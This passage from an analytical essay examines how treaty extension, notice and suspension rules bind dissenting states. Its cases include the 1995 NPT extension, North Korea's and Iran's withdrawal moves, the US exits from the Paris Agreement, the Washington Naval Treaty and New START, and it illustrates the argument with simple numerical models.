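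The newer arrangement, the Visiting Forces Agreement, is also harder to end by inaction because it continues until one side gives 180 days' notice. President Rodrigo Duterte gave notice in February 2020, as Courthouse News reported in *Philippines Says It Will Boot Out US Troops*. He suspended the notice before it took effect and withdrew it in 2021. If the agreement had needed renewal then, he could have ended it by doing nothing.

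## The Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1995: extension by majority with withdrawal kept open

Article X.2 of the NPT let a majority of the parties decide how long the treaty would continue after its first 25 years, which ended in March 1995. No single government could therefore end the treaty by refusing to renew it, as the Philippines could close the American bases by refusing a new treaty.

Under the NPT, the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China must negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, but they have no deadline for giving up their weapons. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

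Dhanapala and Rydell (2005) explain in *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* that the parties met to decide how long to extend the treaty, not whether to, so the conference could not end it at once. Jayantha Dhanapala, a Sri Lankan diplomat, presided. A party that wanted the treaty to end could hope at best for a short final term. Otherwise it had to withdraw under the supreme-interests clause in Article X.1, which requires three months' notice. In the model, these clauses together keep a dissenter in the treaty if its B lies between L and W.

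### A 25-year trial

Koremenos treats the first 25 years as a trial period. In 1968 governments could not know how the treaty would divide its benefits, for instance whether inspections would hamper their nuclear industries or whether their rivals would remain without nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had proposed a treaty of unlimited duration, but US allies including Italy and West Germany objected. A fixed first term let such states learn how the treaty worked before committing permanently.

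Suppose a state thinks it is equally likely to gain 15 units or lose 20 from a treaty in each 25-year period, and will learn which only at the end of the first period. That first period is worth −2.5 on average. If the treaty turns out well, the state stays and gains another 15. If it turns out badly, the state leaves, losing 12 if it has to withdraw and, for simplicity, nothing if it can let the treaty lapse. Joining a permanent treaty is then worth −1 on average, so the state declines. Joining a treaty that it can let lapse after 25 years is worth 5, so it signs.

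Under a majority vote, the value of the trial depends on what the other parties have learned. A state certain to be outvoted gets no more from the trial than from a permanent treaty. If it has an even chance of being outvoted, joining is worth 2. A majority vote therefore protects a state when most members are disappointed with the treaty, but not when it alone is disappointed. Article X.2 gave even less protection, because a disappointed majority could not end the treaty immediately.

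By 1995 the parties knew that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while it was a party to the treaty and that North Korea had threatened to leave. They also knew how little the nuclear-weapon states had disarmed. According to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995), Malaysia told the conference that the two largest arsenals held 40,000 warheads, up from 38,700 in 1970, and that the other three had grown from 400 to almost 1,200.

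### Counting the votes

In the early 1990s most parties had not decided how to vote. Selezneva (2025), in *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension*, gives an estimate from the time that about 170 states would attend and that any option would need at least 86 votes. But Article X.2 requires a majority of all parties, not just those attending. With 178 parties the threshold was 90, and absences and abstentions made a majority harder to reach.

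Russia and the Western nuclear-weapon states campaigned for indefinite, unconditional extension and sent high-level visitors to almost every country. Their opponents were less organised. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, met in Bandung, Indonesia, during the conference's second week and failed to agree on a common position.

Parties had submitted three proposals by the deadline of 5 May. Canada's draft proposed extending the treaty indefinitely. It had 103 sponsors, including Canada, and eight more joined later, according to the United Nations' *1995 Review and Extension Conference Final Document Part I* (1995). Mexico alone sponsored a proposal that combined indefinite extension with a list of disarmament measures. Indonesia and ten other states, later joined by three more, proposed successive 25-year periods, each beginning automatically unless the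 parties voted to stop. Iran and North Korea were among the fourteen sponsors.

Canada's draft had 111 sponsors, 21 more than it needed, but some of that support may not have been firm. Non-aligned states wanted a secret ballot because they feared pressure, while the Western and Eastern groups wanted a roll call. Malaysia said afterwards that a secret ballot would have produced a different outcome, and Nigeria said that several other states privately preferred 25-year periods.

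The conference never voted, so nobody can check this. Canada's draft would have failed only if at least 22 of its sponsors had abandoned it and no other state had supported it. Dhanapala thought the result was uncertain, mainly because many of those sponsors found Mexico's draft attractive. But Mexico's draft also made the treaty permanent, so a secret ballot would probably have changed the conditions attached to the extension more than its length.

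### The package

Dhanapala wanted to avoid a vote, even one that supporters of indefinite extension would win, because he thought an open split would suggest that the parties had little confidence in the treaty. He assembled a group of 25 states, including the five nuclear powers and several of their critics, to work out what the non-nuclear states should receive in return for making the treaty permanent. South Africa, which had given up its own nuclear weapons, supplied the main idea, which was to adopt a set of principles for measuring progress and a stronger process for reviewing it.

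The conference adopted three decisions on 11 May. One provided for preparatory meetings, normally of ten working days, in each of the three years before a review conference, which would be held every five years. Another set out principles and objectives, including a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996, early negotiations on a ban on producing material for bombs, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons. The third extended the treaty indefinitely "as a majority exists" for doing so. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995* describes this as "a consensus that a majority existed". States could accept that statement without saying they belonged to the majority.

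The Arab states also wanted something done about Israel, which had nuclear facilities outside inspection and had not joined the treaty. Fourteen of them sponsored a resolution but did not press it after Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States offered another. The adopted text called on all states in the Middle East "without exception" to join and urged progress towards a zone free of weapons of mass destruction, but it did not name Israel. Iraq complained that the United States would allow the text to name Israel only if it also named Djibouti, Oman and the United Arab Emirates, according to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 18th Meeting* (1995). Arab states have since maintained that they agreed to the indefinite extension because of this resolution, according to UNIDIR's *1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference adopts resolution Middle East*.

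According to Rauf and Johnson's *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension*, 174 parties approved the decisions without a vote. Several then objected. Syria said it could not agree to the extension unless Israel joined the treaty. Egypt said it could not support an indefinite extension in those circumstances, and Libya rejected an extension of any length. Iraq, which would have voted no, called the procedure "the tyranny of the majority". Malaysia objected that permanence gave the nuclear-weapon states carte blanche. Iran called the extension "conditional", which suited its politics but had no basis in the text of the third decision.

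The Philippines, which supported permanence, described the first two decisions as "sugar-coating", and later events mostly support that description. Dhanapala regarded them as politically binding, whereas the extension was legally binding. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force. The parties have produced neither a ban on making bomb material nor a Middle East zone. A state that gave up its opposition in return for these promises had little left to bargain with when they went unfulfilled. Under Indonesia's draft, it could have raised the matter again in 2020, when the next 25-year period would have begun.

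### What the decision did to dissenters

The indefinite extension left no further decision to make under Article X.2. From then on the NPT, like the ABM Treaty, had no fixed term, and a party that wanted to leave had to withdraw individually. If the conference had instead chosen a single 25-year extension, every party would have been free of the treaty in 2020 without giving notice, explaining itself or drawing the Security Council's attention.

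The package also raised W a little. Under one of its principles, suppliers should require IAEA inspections of all a country's nuclear activities, and a binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, before making new deals to export nuclear material or specialised equipment. A non-nuclear state that left the treaty could therefore expect trouble buying fuel or technology for its reactors. The extension decision helped the main powers win support for the principle, though it did not create this difficulty.

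None of the states that objected on 11 May has since left because of the extension, but this doesn't show that the majority vote held them, since most probably had no wish to leave. Malaysia and Nigeria both reaffirmed their commitment to the treaty while criticising the decision in their speeches. They wanted tighter constraints on the nuclear powers. If the treaty had ended, their neighbours would have been as free to arm as they were, so in the model their B was below L.

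Libya is a more plausible candidate, since it opposed any extension. It stayed in the treaty while secretly working towards nuclear weapons, and gave up the programme in 2003. Libya may have had a B between L and W, in which case the vote kept it formally bound. But a party that thinks it can cheat without being caught need not incur W. Dhanapala warned that there would be more clandestine programmes if states came to see the treaty as a way to make the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states permanent, and that disappointed parties could use Article X.1 to withdraw.

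### North Korea's two departures

North Korea is the only party that has announced its withdrawal. It first gave notice on 12 March 1993, after the IAEA demanded access to two sites where the agency suspected that North Korea was hiding nuclear waste. In May the Security Council called on it to reconsider. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended the notice on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect. The following year the two governments agreed that North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

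The notice period served here as a deadline for negotiations. By threatening to leave, North Korea got direct talks with Washington and promises of aid, so it benefited from the early steps of withdrawal. In 1995, with its notice still suspended, it co-sponsored the proposal for successive 25-year extensions.

The arrangement collapsed in 2002, and on 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011) explains that North Korea argued it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993 and owed the other parties no further warning.

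The argument is weak. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect, but neither the convention nor the NPT provides for suspending the notice period and resuming it ten years later. If the suspension amounted to a revocation, North Korea needed a new notice. The January announcement might have served as one, in which case the withdrawal would have taken effect on 10 April 2003. If the announcement did not meet the conditions of Article X.1, then under the rule on defective exits that Helfer describes, North Korea never left the treaty.

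The other parties have not settled whether or when North Korea left the treaty. On 12 February 2003 the IAEA's board declared North Korea in "further non-compliance" with its inspection agreement and referred the matter to the Security Council. That finding is consistent with either reading under which North Korea was still a party in February. The NPT's members issued no joint statement on its status. They probably had little reason to, because declaring that North Korea had left would make the exit look lawful, and insisting that it was still bound would show how little they could do about it.

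North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, but its heaviest penalties came after it tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, when the Security Council imposed sanctions and demanded that it return to the treaty. A state that builds a bomb should expect much the same reaction whether its treaty has lapsed or it has withdrawn, so most of these penalties belong in both L and W. North Korea was a determined state, and the 1995 extension had no visible effect in keeping it in the treaty. The Indonesian draft would also have bound it in 2003, and it could have left in the same way.

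### Iran's threats

Iran has also learned that threatening to leave the treaty is useful. Its politicians raised the possibility of withdrawal after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and again after the two countries attacked on 28 February 2026. Iran and the United States signed a memorandum in June on ending the war, but the 60 days for negotiating a final agreement ran out on 17 August. In September Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said the decision on leaving would depend on American behaviour, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026).

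That month members of parliament submitted a withdrawal bill to its presiding board, PressTV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported. The bill's sponsor, Hossein Ali Haji Deligani, argued that membership now brought Iran only harm. Another member, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, disagreed, the Egyptian newspaper Veto (2026) reported. He said senior officials had ruled out withdrawal and that Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon. Merely announcing an exit, or debating one in parliament, could do the country further harm.

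This is close to the reasoning in the model. Iran would gain little by leaving the treaty until it has a weapon to keep, and giving notice would allow its enemies three months to act on the suspicion that it was building one. Part of W can also arise before any notice, if the debate alone alarms other governments.

By late November Iran had not decided whether to leave the treaty. Sputnik's Chinese-language service (2026) reported that the foreign ministry's spokesman said Iran remained a party and would consult Moscow and Beijing but make its own decision. Rezaei had by then said that Iran might leave if military action resumed. The Russian parliamentary newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026) reported that the chairman of the Iranian parliament's national security committee promised to pass a withdrawal law quickly once the leadership chose to leave. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift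 in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) judged that the result of the US midterm elections had made another full-scale attack less likely for now. That would also make Rezaei's condition less likely to be met.

If Iran gives notice of withdrawal, it will have no difficulty citing extraordinary events to justify it. It could quote the 1995 package's statement that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities "jeopardize nuclear safety" and raise serious concerns under international law. Other governments would answer that Iran's facilities were not purely peaceful, but they could not reject the notice.

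The war may also have weakened the treaty as a restraint on Iran, because Iran has already suffered much of the harm that withdrawal might have brought and so has less left to lose by leaving. In the earlier worked example, a state valued 54 months of freedom at 21.6 but stayed because it would lose 30 by withdrawing. If it had already suffered a third of that loss while still a member, it would lose only another 20 by withdrawing, and it would leave. The argument has a limit, since Iran could still lose a great deal in new attacks.

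### The leading states were in the majority

The leading states wanted the NPT extended, so its extension does not show that a majority vote can hold a leading state in a treaty against its will. Most arms treaties place the heaviest demands on the party with the most weapons. The NPT instead places them on non-nuclear states, which must forgo nuclear weapons altogether, while the five nuclear powers promise not to pass theirs on and to negotiate about reducing them. If the treaty had ended, the United States and Russia would have faced more nuclear-armed states and gained few freedoms they wanted.

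To get the NPT extended, the United States dropped its demand for a special opportunity to leave the test-ban treaty after ten years. It did so before the 1995 conference. Britain and France gave up their wish to keep testing in exceptional circumstances. Dhanapala still thought the nuclear powers had pursued a "lowest cost strategy", because they offered little on the other subjects that mattered to developing countries.

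In theory, the critics had one strong source of leverage, because a majority could have voted for a short final term and threatened the nuclear powers with the loss of a treaty they valued. But the non-nuclear states would have lost it too, and many of them feared their neighbours more than they resented Washington. Malaysia and its allies asked for disarmament commitments with dates. By Malaysia's account, the nuclear-weapon states rebuffed them because they were confident they had the votes.

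Bangladesh defended the outcome better than most supporters did, by pointing out that an indefinite extension also made the nuclear powers' duty to pursue disarmament permanent. This is correct, and a lapse would have ended that duty along with the treaty's other obligations. But the duty has no timetable, and a disappointed non-nuclear state's main sanction is to withdraw, which would probably hurt that state more than the United States.

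The majority also could not have used its vote to impose a timetable, because Article X.2 let it decide only how long the treaty would last. A new obligation required an amendment, which every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty must approve, according to the text published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Even an approved amendment binds only the parties that ratify it. The United States wanted to keep the treaty, and the majority could outvote it only on the treaty's length.

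## The Paris Agreement and the Washington Naval Treaty: when the exit right is delayed

Every arms treaty described so far let a party leave within six months of giving notice. The conclusion that an extension rule cannot hold a determined state depends on this short notice period, because an outvoted state can leave soon enough to enjoy most of the freedom it wanted. Some treaties delay exit by barring notice for the first few years, requiring a long notice period, or both.

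The earlier worked example shows roughly how much this could matter. Suppose a majority extends a treaty by 60 months over the objection of a state that would lose W = 30 by withdrawing. The state withdraws only if b, the value it places on each month of freedom, exceeds the figure in the last column.

| Delay between the extension and release | Months of freedom gained | b above which the state withdraws |
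|---|---|---|
| 6 months' notice | 54 | 0.56 |
| 12 months' notice | 48 | 0.63 |
| 24 months' notice | 36 | 0.83 |
| No notice for 36 months, then 12 months' notice | 12 | 2.5 |

The state with b = 1, which withdrew in the earlier example, stays in the treaty under the last rule. This holds only if the three-year bar restarts with the extension and the state does not anticipate the vote and give notice beforehand. The table also assumes that a state keeps meeting its obligations until its release, which the United States did not do under the Paris Agreement.

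### Article 28 and the first American exit

The Paris Agreement on climate change, adopted in December 2015, has no end date and therefore no extension rule. The United Nations' *Paris Agreement* (2025), a notice to the parties, quotes the withdrawal clause, Article 28. A party must have been bound by the agreement for three years before it can give notice of withdrawal. The withdrawal takes effect a year after the UN receives that notice, or later if the party prefers.

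Huikuri and Shim measure how strict an investment treaty's exit clause is by asking how long a state would stay bound if it tried to leave the day after ratifying. By that measure, the Paris Agreement binds a state for about four years and the ABM Treaty for six months.

The Paris Agreement entered into force for the United States on 4 November 2016, four days before Donald Trump won the presidency. Trump announced the withdrawal on 1 June 2017, but the United States could not give notice until November 2019. It left on 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. Joe Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the agreement bound the United States again 30 days later. The United States was out for 107 days, only 77 of them during Trump's term.

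In 2017 Trump had also offered to negotiate a return on better terms. Climate Analytics, a climate research institute, pointed out that the United States could not re-enter an agreement it had not yet left, and that it could not leave before November 2020. The delay weakened Trump's bargaining position, since other governments could wait for the next American election.

American policy changed much faster. According to the White House transcript of his June 2017 announcement, Trump said that the United States would stop implementing the agreement that day. This meant dropping its emissions target and ending payments to the Green Climate Fund, which helps developing countries. The United States had paid $1 billion of the $3 billion it had pledged to the fund, according to Science News.

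The agreement gave other governments little to enforce. Each party must communicate a new national contribution every five years, but it sets its own target and has no binding duty to meet it (*Paris Agreement*, copy published by the state of Hawaii, 2017). Trump's announcement arguably breached a vaguer duty to pursue domestic measures aimed at the target, but nobody could penalise the United States for that.

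The Paris Agreement's weakness was partly deliberate. Michael Gerrard, a climate lawyer at Columbia University, explains in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) that President Obama joined without a Senate vote on the ground that the agreement imposed no binding legal obligations on the United States. Enforceable targets would have required the approval of two thirds of the Senate, which Obama had no prospect of getting. The lack of binding obligations let the United States join, but it also meant that the delay on withdrawal kept the country bound to very little.

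### The second exit and the climate convention

The second exit took about a year. Trump ordered the withdrawal on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The UN received the notice a week later, and the United States left on 27 January 2026. It is the only country to have quit the agreement, and it has now done so twice (Schonhardt, 2026, *So long, Paris*).

The same three-year bar on giving notice of withdrawal under Article 28 restarted when the United States rejoined in February 2021, and it expired in February 2024, while Biden was still president. In 2016 the United States had joined at the end of a presidency, so the bar applied almost entirely during the term of a successor who wanted to leave. If a president joins in the first weeks of a term, the bar expires before the next president takes office. Negotiators who want to bind the next government would need a longer bar,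 or one that restarts at intervals.

The White House's *Executive Order 14162* (2025) declared that the United States would consider its withdrawal effective, and any related obligations ended, as soon as it gave notice. This contradicts Article 28, which delays withdrawal, and the UN recorded the later date. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *We're out of the Paris Agreement—again!*, from a think tank that supports the withdrawal, follows the order in counting the second exit as immediate and four years long. Legally, the absence will last a little over three years if the next president applies to rejoin on taking office in January 2029.

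Trump also decided to leave the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement. The convention has the same three-year bar on withdrawal and one-year notice period, but the bar expired in the 1990s. The United States gave notice on 27 February 2026, and its withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027 (United Nations, 2026). In December 2026 it is outside the Paris Agreement but still a party to the convention. It could lawfully revoke its notice until late February, but this is very unlikely because Trump remains president, even though the Democrats take control of Congress in January.

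The convention also offered a faster way out of the Paris Agreement in 2017. As Carbon Brief explains, a state that leaves the convention also leaves its related agreements. If Trump had given notice under the convention in June 2017, the United States would have left both treaties a year later, 29 months before it actually left the Paris Agreement. He didn't do so. Leaving the convention would have been a larger step, because the Senate had approved it unanimously in 1992. But the choice also suggests that his administration found it easy to stay in the Paris Agreement while ignoring most of its terms.

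Leaving the convention could make it much harder for the United States to rejoin the Paris Agreement. A state must belong to the convention before it can rejoin the agreement, and membership of the convention takes effect 90 days after a state submits its documents. Several American lawyers told Carbon Brief that the Senate's consent from 1992 would still allow a future president to rejoin the convention, but Gerrard replied that no court has tested this theory. Joanna Depledge, a Cambridge researcher who studies the climate talks, thinks that the United States would need a new Senate vote and therefore has no way back. At the UN climate summit in Turkey in November 2026, Democratic politicians promised to return to the Paris Agreement "with humility", according to *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (Volcovici, 2026).

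### What the delay bound

Huikuri and Shim conclude that Article 28 essentially muted the real impact of the first withdrawal. They are right about membership, since the United States remained a party for nearly all of Trump's first term and Biden could bring it back before it had missed much. The 30-day rule for joining would have made returning just as easy after a longer absence, so the delay mainly kept the absence short.

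The Paris Agreement's exit delay barely constrained US emissions policy. In the table above, a state facing a three-year bar and a year's notice gains only 12 months of freedom from a 60-month extension. But Trump gained most of the practical freedom on the day he announced the withdrawal, and the delay postponed only the legal exit.

The two terms also differ in ways that Article 28 cannot explain, because a notice period constrains only a government that is willing to observe it. During the first term, American officials said they would follow the exit procedure and kept attending the talks. During the year's notice in 2025, the United States sent no delegation, stopped paying its contributions to the convention and failed to report its emissions, which breached the convention. It suffered no obvious penalty. By November 2026 it had stopped trying to reduce its emissions and had missed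 the annual summit for the second year running, as Gelles and Friedman (2026) reported in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*.

That finding may not carry over to arms control. A government can abandon a climate policy without committing a violation that others can clearly identify, but building a battleship under a ban on battleships is much harder to defend as compliance.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

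In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their navies. The treaty (His Majesty's Stationery Office, *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, 1924) capped the total tonnage of replacement battleships and battlecruisers at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No replacement could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, no party could start building one before November 1931.

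Article XXIII kept the Washington Naval Treaty in force until 31 December 1936. If no party gave notice by the end of 1934, the treaty would continue until two years after one of them gave notice. One party's notice would end the treaty for all five. Since the treaty took effect in August 1923, a party that wanted to leave the next day would have stayed bound for more than 13 years.

This was an automatic rollover, but a government that gave notice a week after the deadline would have been free only a week later than planned. Under the environmental agreement with five-year renewal periods described earlier, the same week's delay could keep a state bound for years.

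Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline. Its ambassador said Japan wanted to abolish the fixed ratios between the navies and could not agree to continue the treaty. According to *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Tokyo had asked all the parties to give notice together, but none agreed. The United States made a similar request to Russia over the ABM Treaty in 2001 and also had to act alone.

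The American reply was mild. Hull (1934), in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, accepted that any nation has the right "not to renew a treaty" and stressed that the limits would apply for two more years, during which the parties could negotiate. An American telegram in the State Department's published records objected to "tying a can on Japan" for exercising a legal right, when its illegal act was violating a different treaty, on China. American officials treated Japan's notice much like a refusal to renew. That suggests a loss closer to L than to W, though Washington may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel.

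### How far the limits held

The main limits held until the end. The encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty* records that the parties respected them and then extended them in a treaty signed in London in 1930. In that treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, the parties promised not to start replacement battleships between 1931 and 1936, though France and Italy could still build the ships that the 1922 treaty had allowed them to start in 1927 and 1929.

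Several Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the treaty's 10,000-ton limit, and their governments hid this. But Japan started no new battleship while the treaty lasted. Britain laid down two on 1 January 1937, the day after it ended.

The notice period delayed construction without stopping preparation. Japanese designers began work in 1934 on the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with guns of about 18 inches. Japan laid it down in November 1937, less than three years after its ambassador had denied any intention of "naval aggrandisement". During the two-year notice period, other naval powers negotiated another treaty in London in 1936, which sought to extend some limits until 1942 but had little effect without Japan and Italy.

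Japan's restraint before 1937 is some evidence that a long delay can hold a state that has already decided to leave. The treaty restricted large ships that took years to build and were difficult to hide, so an early start would have brought Japan a small lead and a lot of attention. Breaking the limits in 1935 would also have freed the United States to respond with a much larger shipbuilding industry. Nobody can tell how much of the restraint was due to the exit clause and how much to fear of an American response.

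### Why a state might accept such a lock

The same industrial gap helps explain why Japan signed. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the head of Japan's delegation, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, saw that mutual limits would force the Americans to reduce the fleet that threatened Japan. Isoroku Yamamoto, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had served in Washington and believed that the United States could outbuild Japan by more than the treaty's five-to-three ratio. For a state in this position, a clause that delays its own exit is worth accepting because it also delays the stronger state's exit.

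The early sacrifices were another reason for the delay. The treaty listed 28 American battleships and battlecruisers for disposal at the outset, 13 of them unfinished, though the navy could convert two into aircraft carriers. It had to make the rest useless for war within six months and finish scrapping them within eighteen. A government would be foolish to do this if its rivals could leave the following year with their fleets intact. Huikuri and Shim summarise Koremenos and Nau as arguing more generally that long waiting periods suit treaties in which one party's early exit would harm those that remain.

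The treaty was also less rigid than its dates suggest. A party that thought its security had changed could call a conference to reconsider the treaty, and the United States had to arrange another after eight years to consider new technology. A party at war could suspend most of its obligations after giving notice if it believed the war affected its naval security. The others could then do the same if they failed to agree on changes. Each party therefore gave up its ordinary right to leave in peacetime but kept a large exception for war.

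None of this shows that a delay can hold a leading state that badly wants to leave. In 1934, the United States and Britain, which had the largest fleets, wanted the treaty to continue. The United States had agreed to a long delay before it could leave at a time when building more ships would have been expensive and Congress was reluctant to pay for them, so it probably expected B to stay low. A government that foresees a decisive new weapon has strong reason to refuse such a clause.

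### Obligations that outlast withdrawal

A survival clause, common in investment treaties, lets a state leave quickly but keeps some of its obligations in force. The Energy Charter Treaty, signed in 1994, protects foreign investors in the energy sector. Huikuri and Shim note that its survival clause covers existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws, which is unusually long. Italy left at the start of 2016, but a British oil company filed a claim against it in 2017 over a refused drilling permit. A tribunal awarded the company about €190 million in 2022, but a review committee annulled the award in 2025.

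A clause like this can reduce B enough to keep a government in the treaty. Suppose that 80 per cent of the claims a government fears come from existing investments. If it withdraws on six months' notice during a 60-month extension, it gains 54 months of freedom, but only from the remaining 20 per cent of claims. At b = 1, B is therefore 10.8 instead of 54. If W is 30, the government stays because B is now less than W.

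The Energy Charter Treaty's clause is enforceable because investors can take a state to arbitration after it leaves. An arms treaty would need another way to enforce surviving duties, and those duties would have to be narrow enough for a former party to accept. The 1922 naval treaty had two modest duties of this kind. A party that suspended its obligations during a war still could not turn scrapped ships back into warships, or take for its own use the warships it was building for other countries. These duties survived a suspension, but not the end of the treaty.

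Scrapping the ships had a more lasting effect than either duty. When the treaty ended, the United States could build again, but it could not recover the ships it had destroyed. It laid down its first new battleship in October 1937, which did not enter service until April 1941.

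## New START: one extension, a suspension and expiry in 2026

Either party could leave New START, the 2010 US–Russian nuclear treaty, on three months' notice, whereas Japan had to give two years' notice to leave the Washington Naval Treaty. Neither party gave notice in fifteen years. The United States bargained over the extension, Russia suspended its participation without leaving, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

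### The duration clause

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Article XIV of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* set a ten-year term, which began on 5 February 2011 and would end early if a new agreement replaced the treaty. The parties could extend the term by up to five years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* (2026), the text does not specify whether they could split those years into shorter extensions, but they could not extend the treaty past February 2026.

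The extension clause let a later president extend the treaty without winning two thirds of the Senate again, an advantage the model leaves out. The Senate had already approved the clause along with the rest of the treaty in December 2010, by a vote of 71 to 26 (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2022).

### The first deadline

In his first call with Vladimir Putin as president, in January 2017, Donald Trump called New START a "bad deal", according to a timeline by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). He later withdrew the United States from the INF and Open Skies treaties but not from New START, which was due to expire on 5 February 2021, sixteen days after the next inauguration.

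Some members of Congress tried to protect New START with a defence bill, introduced in the House in May 2019, that would have barred the use of its funds to withdraw from the treaty unless Russia was violating it. The bill could only recommend an extension, because a president needs no money to let a treaty lapse.

Talks with Russia began in Vienna in June 2020. The American negotiator, Marshall Billingslea, had suggested that Washington would not extend the treaty unless China joined the talks, according to the Congressional Research Service. China refused because its arsenal was far smaller. Billingslea then suggested that Russia press China to join, but the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, refused. Russian officials argued that a multilateral treaty should also include Britain and France, and Washington rejected that idea.

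By October the United States had dropped the demand for China's immediate participation. It offered a one-year extension if both sides froze their whole arsenals for a short time, including the stored and short-range warheads that New START did not limit. Ryabkov rejected this. According to The Moscow Times (2021), Putin proposed a one-year extension of his own, and then indicated that Russia would accept the freeze if Washington added no verification conditions. Robert O'Brien, the US national security adviser, turned that down.

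Joe Biden won the election in November. The day after his inauguration he said he would seek the full five-year extension without conditions, and the two governments agreed on 3 February, two days before the treaty would have lapsed. *U.S. Extends New START Nuclear Treaty With Russia as Rifts Rise* (Tandon, 2021) reported that the administration hoped to prevent an arms race, even as it quarrelled with Moscow over the jailing of opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

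Analysts still dispute whether the pressure of 2020 achieved anything. Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, considers the talks well conducted and blames Putin for the lack of progress. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes three years with few constructive discussions, followed by a late proposal with conditions that Russia rejected. Russia's move from refusing a freeze to accepting one suggests that the threat of a lapse had some effect, though neither account gives this much weight. But Russia accepted only a freeze that nobody could verify, because satellites cannot count warheads in a bunker. The concession therefore had little value, and Washington never secured the freeze.

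The timing also weakened the American position. A threat to let a treaty lapse is weaker when the government making it may be out of office by the expiry date. In October 2020 Moscow had to wait only a few weeks to learn whether the next president would want the treaty, and it had little reason to make concessions before then. If Trump had won, the same threat would have been much stronger in November.

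Biden had only sixteen days before the treaty expired, and he wanted to keep it, so he could not credibly have threatened to let it lapse. This weakens the criticism that he gave Russia what it wanted and got nothing extra in return. A one-year extension would have expired on 5 February 2022, nineteen days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### Russia suspends

The two governments stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When Washington tried to restart them in 2022, Moscow refused, complaining that sanctions on travel kept its own inspectors out of the United States. In November it postponed a meeting in Cairo on resuming inspections. On 21 February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine and other hostile acts. The defence ministry promised that Russia would keep to the limits on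 warheads and launchers. But Russia stopped exchanging data on nuclear forces, as Isachenkov (2023) reported the following month in *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*.

New START had no suspension clause. Under the Vienna Convention, a state may suspend a treaty with the other party's consent, and may also have grounds to do so after a material breach or a fundamental change of circumstances. The Russian foreign ministry hinted at both grounds. It accused the United States of seriously violating the numerical limits and argued that American conduct over Ukraine had created a security environment at odds with the treaty's preamble. Washington denied any violation and called the suspension "legally invalid", as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) notes, but no court was in a position to decide the dispute.

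The United States responded to Russia's conduct by withholding its own data and barring Russian inspectors, though it could have treated that conduct as a reason to end the treaty. It described these steps as countermeasures, a lawful way for an injured state to suspend its own performance without leaving a treaty. For the treaty's last three years, both sides said they were observing the limits, but neither allowed the other to check.

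Suspension had several advantages for Russia over withdrawal. It took effect at once and required no statement about supreme interests. Russia could reverse it, and the foreign ministry said it might do so if Washington worked towards "general de-escalation". Above all, Russia could choose which obligations to drop. During a war against a country that the United States was arming, Russia wanted to keep American inspectors away from its nuclear bases, but it had no obvious wish to free the United States from the limit on warheads. Schneider quotes a Federation of American Scientists estimate that, without the treaty, the United States could deploy 3,570 strategic warheads and Russia 2,475, but thinks the Russian figure is far too low.

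Suppose, using invented numbers, that keeping inspectors out was worth 10 to Russia, but that it would lose 6 if the United States were free to deploy more warheads. Freedom from the whole treaty (B) was then worth only 4, so Russia would not withdraw if W was 8. If Russia lost 4 by suspending verification, through missing American data and diplomatic damage, it would still come out 6 ahead. This order of preference fits what Russia did.

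The option to suspend weakens the majority-vote rule. In the earlier example, the others could hold a state with b = 0.4 for a 60-month extension because withdrawing would gain it 21.6 but lose it 30. Suppose it could suspend all its obligations and lose only 15. With no notice period to wait out, it would gain 24, so it would suspend. The vote would then hold only states with b between about 0.08 and 0.25, instead of 0.08 and 0.56. A good notice clause does not help much, because a state that suspends never gives notice.

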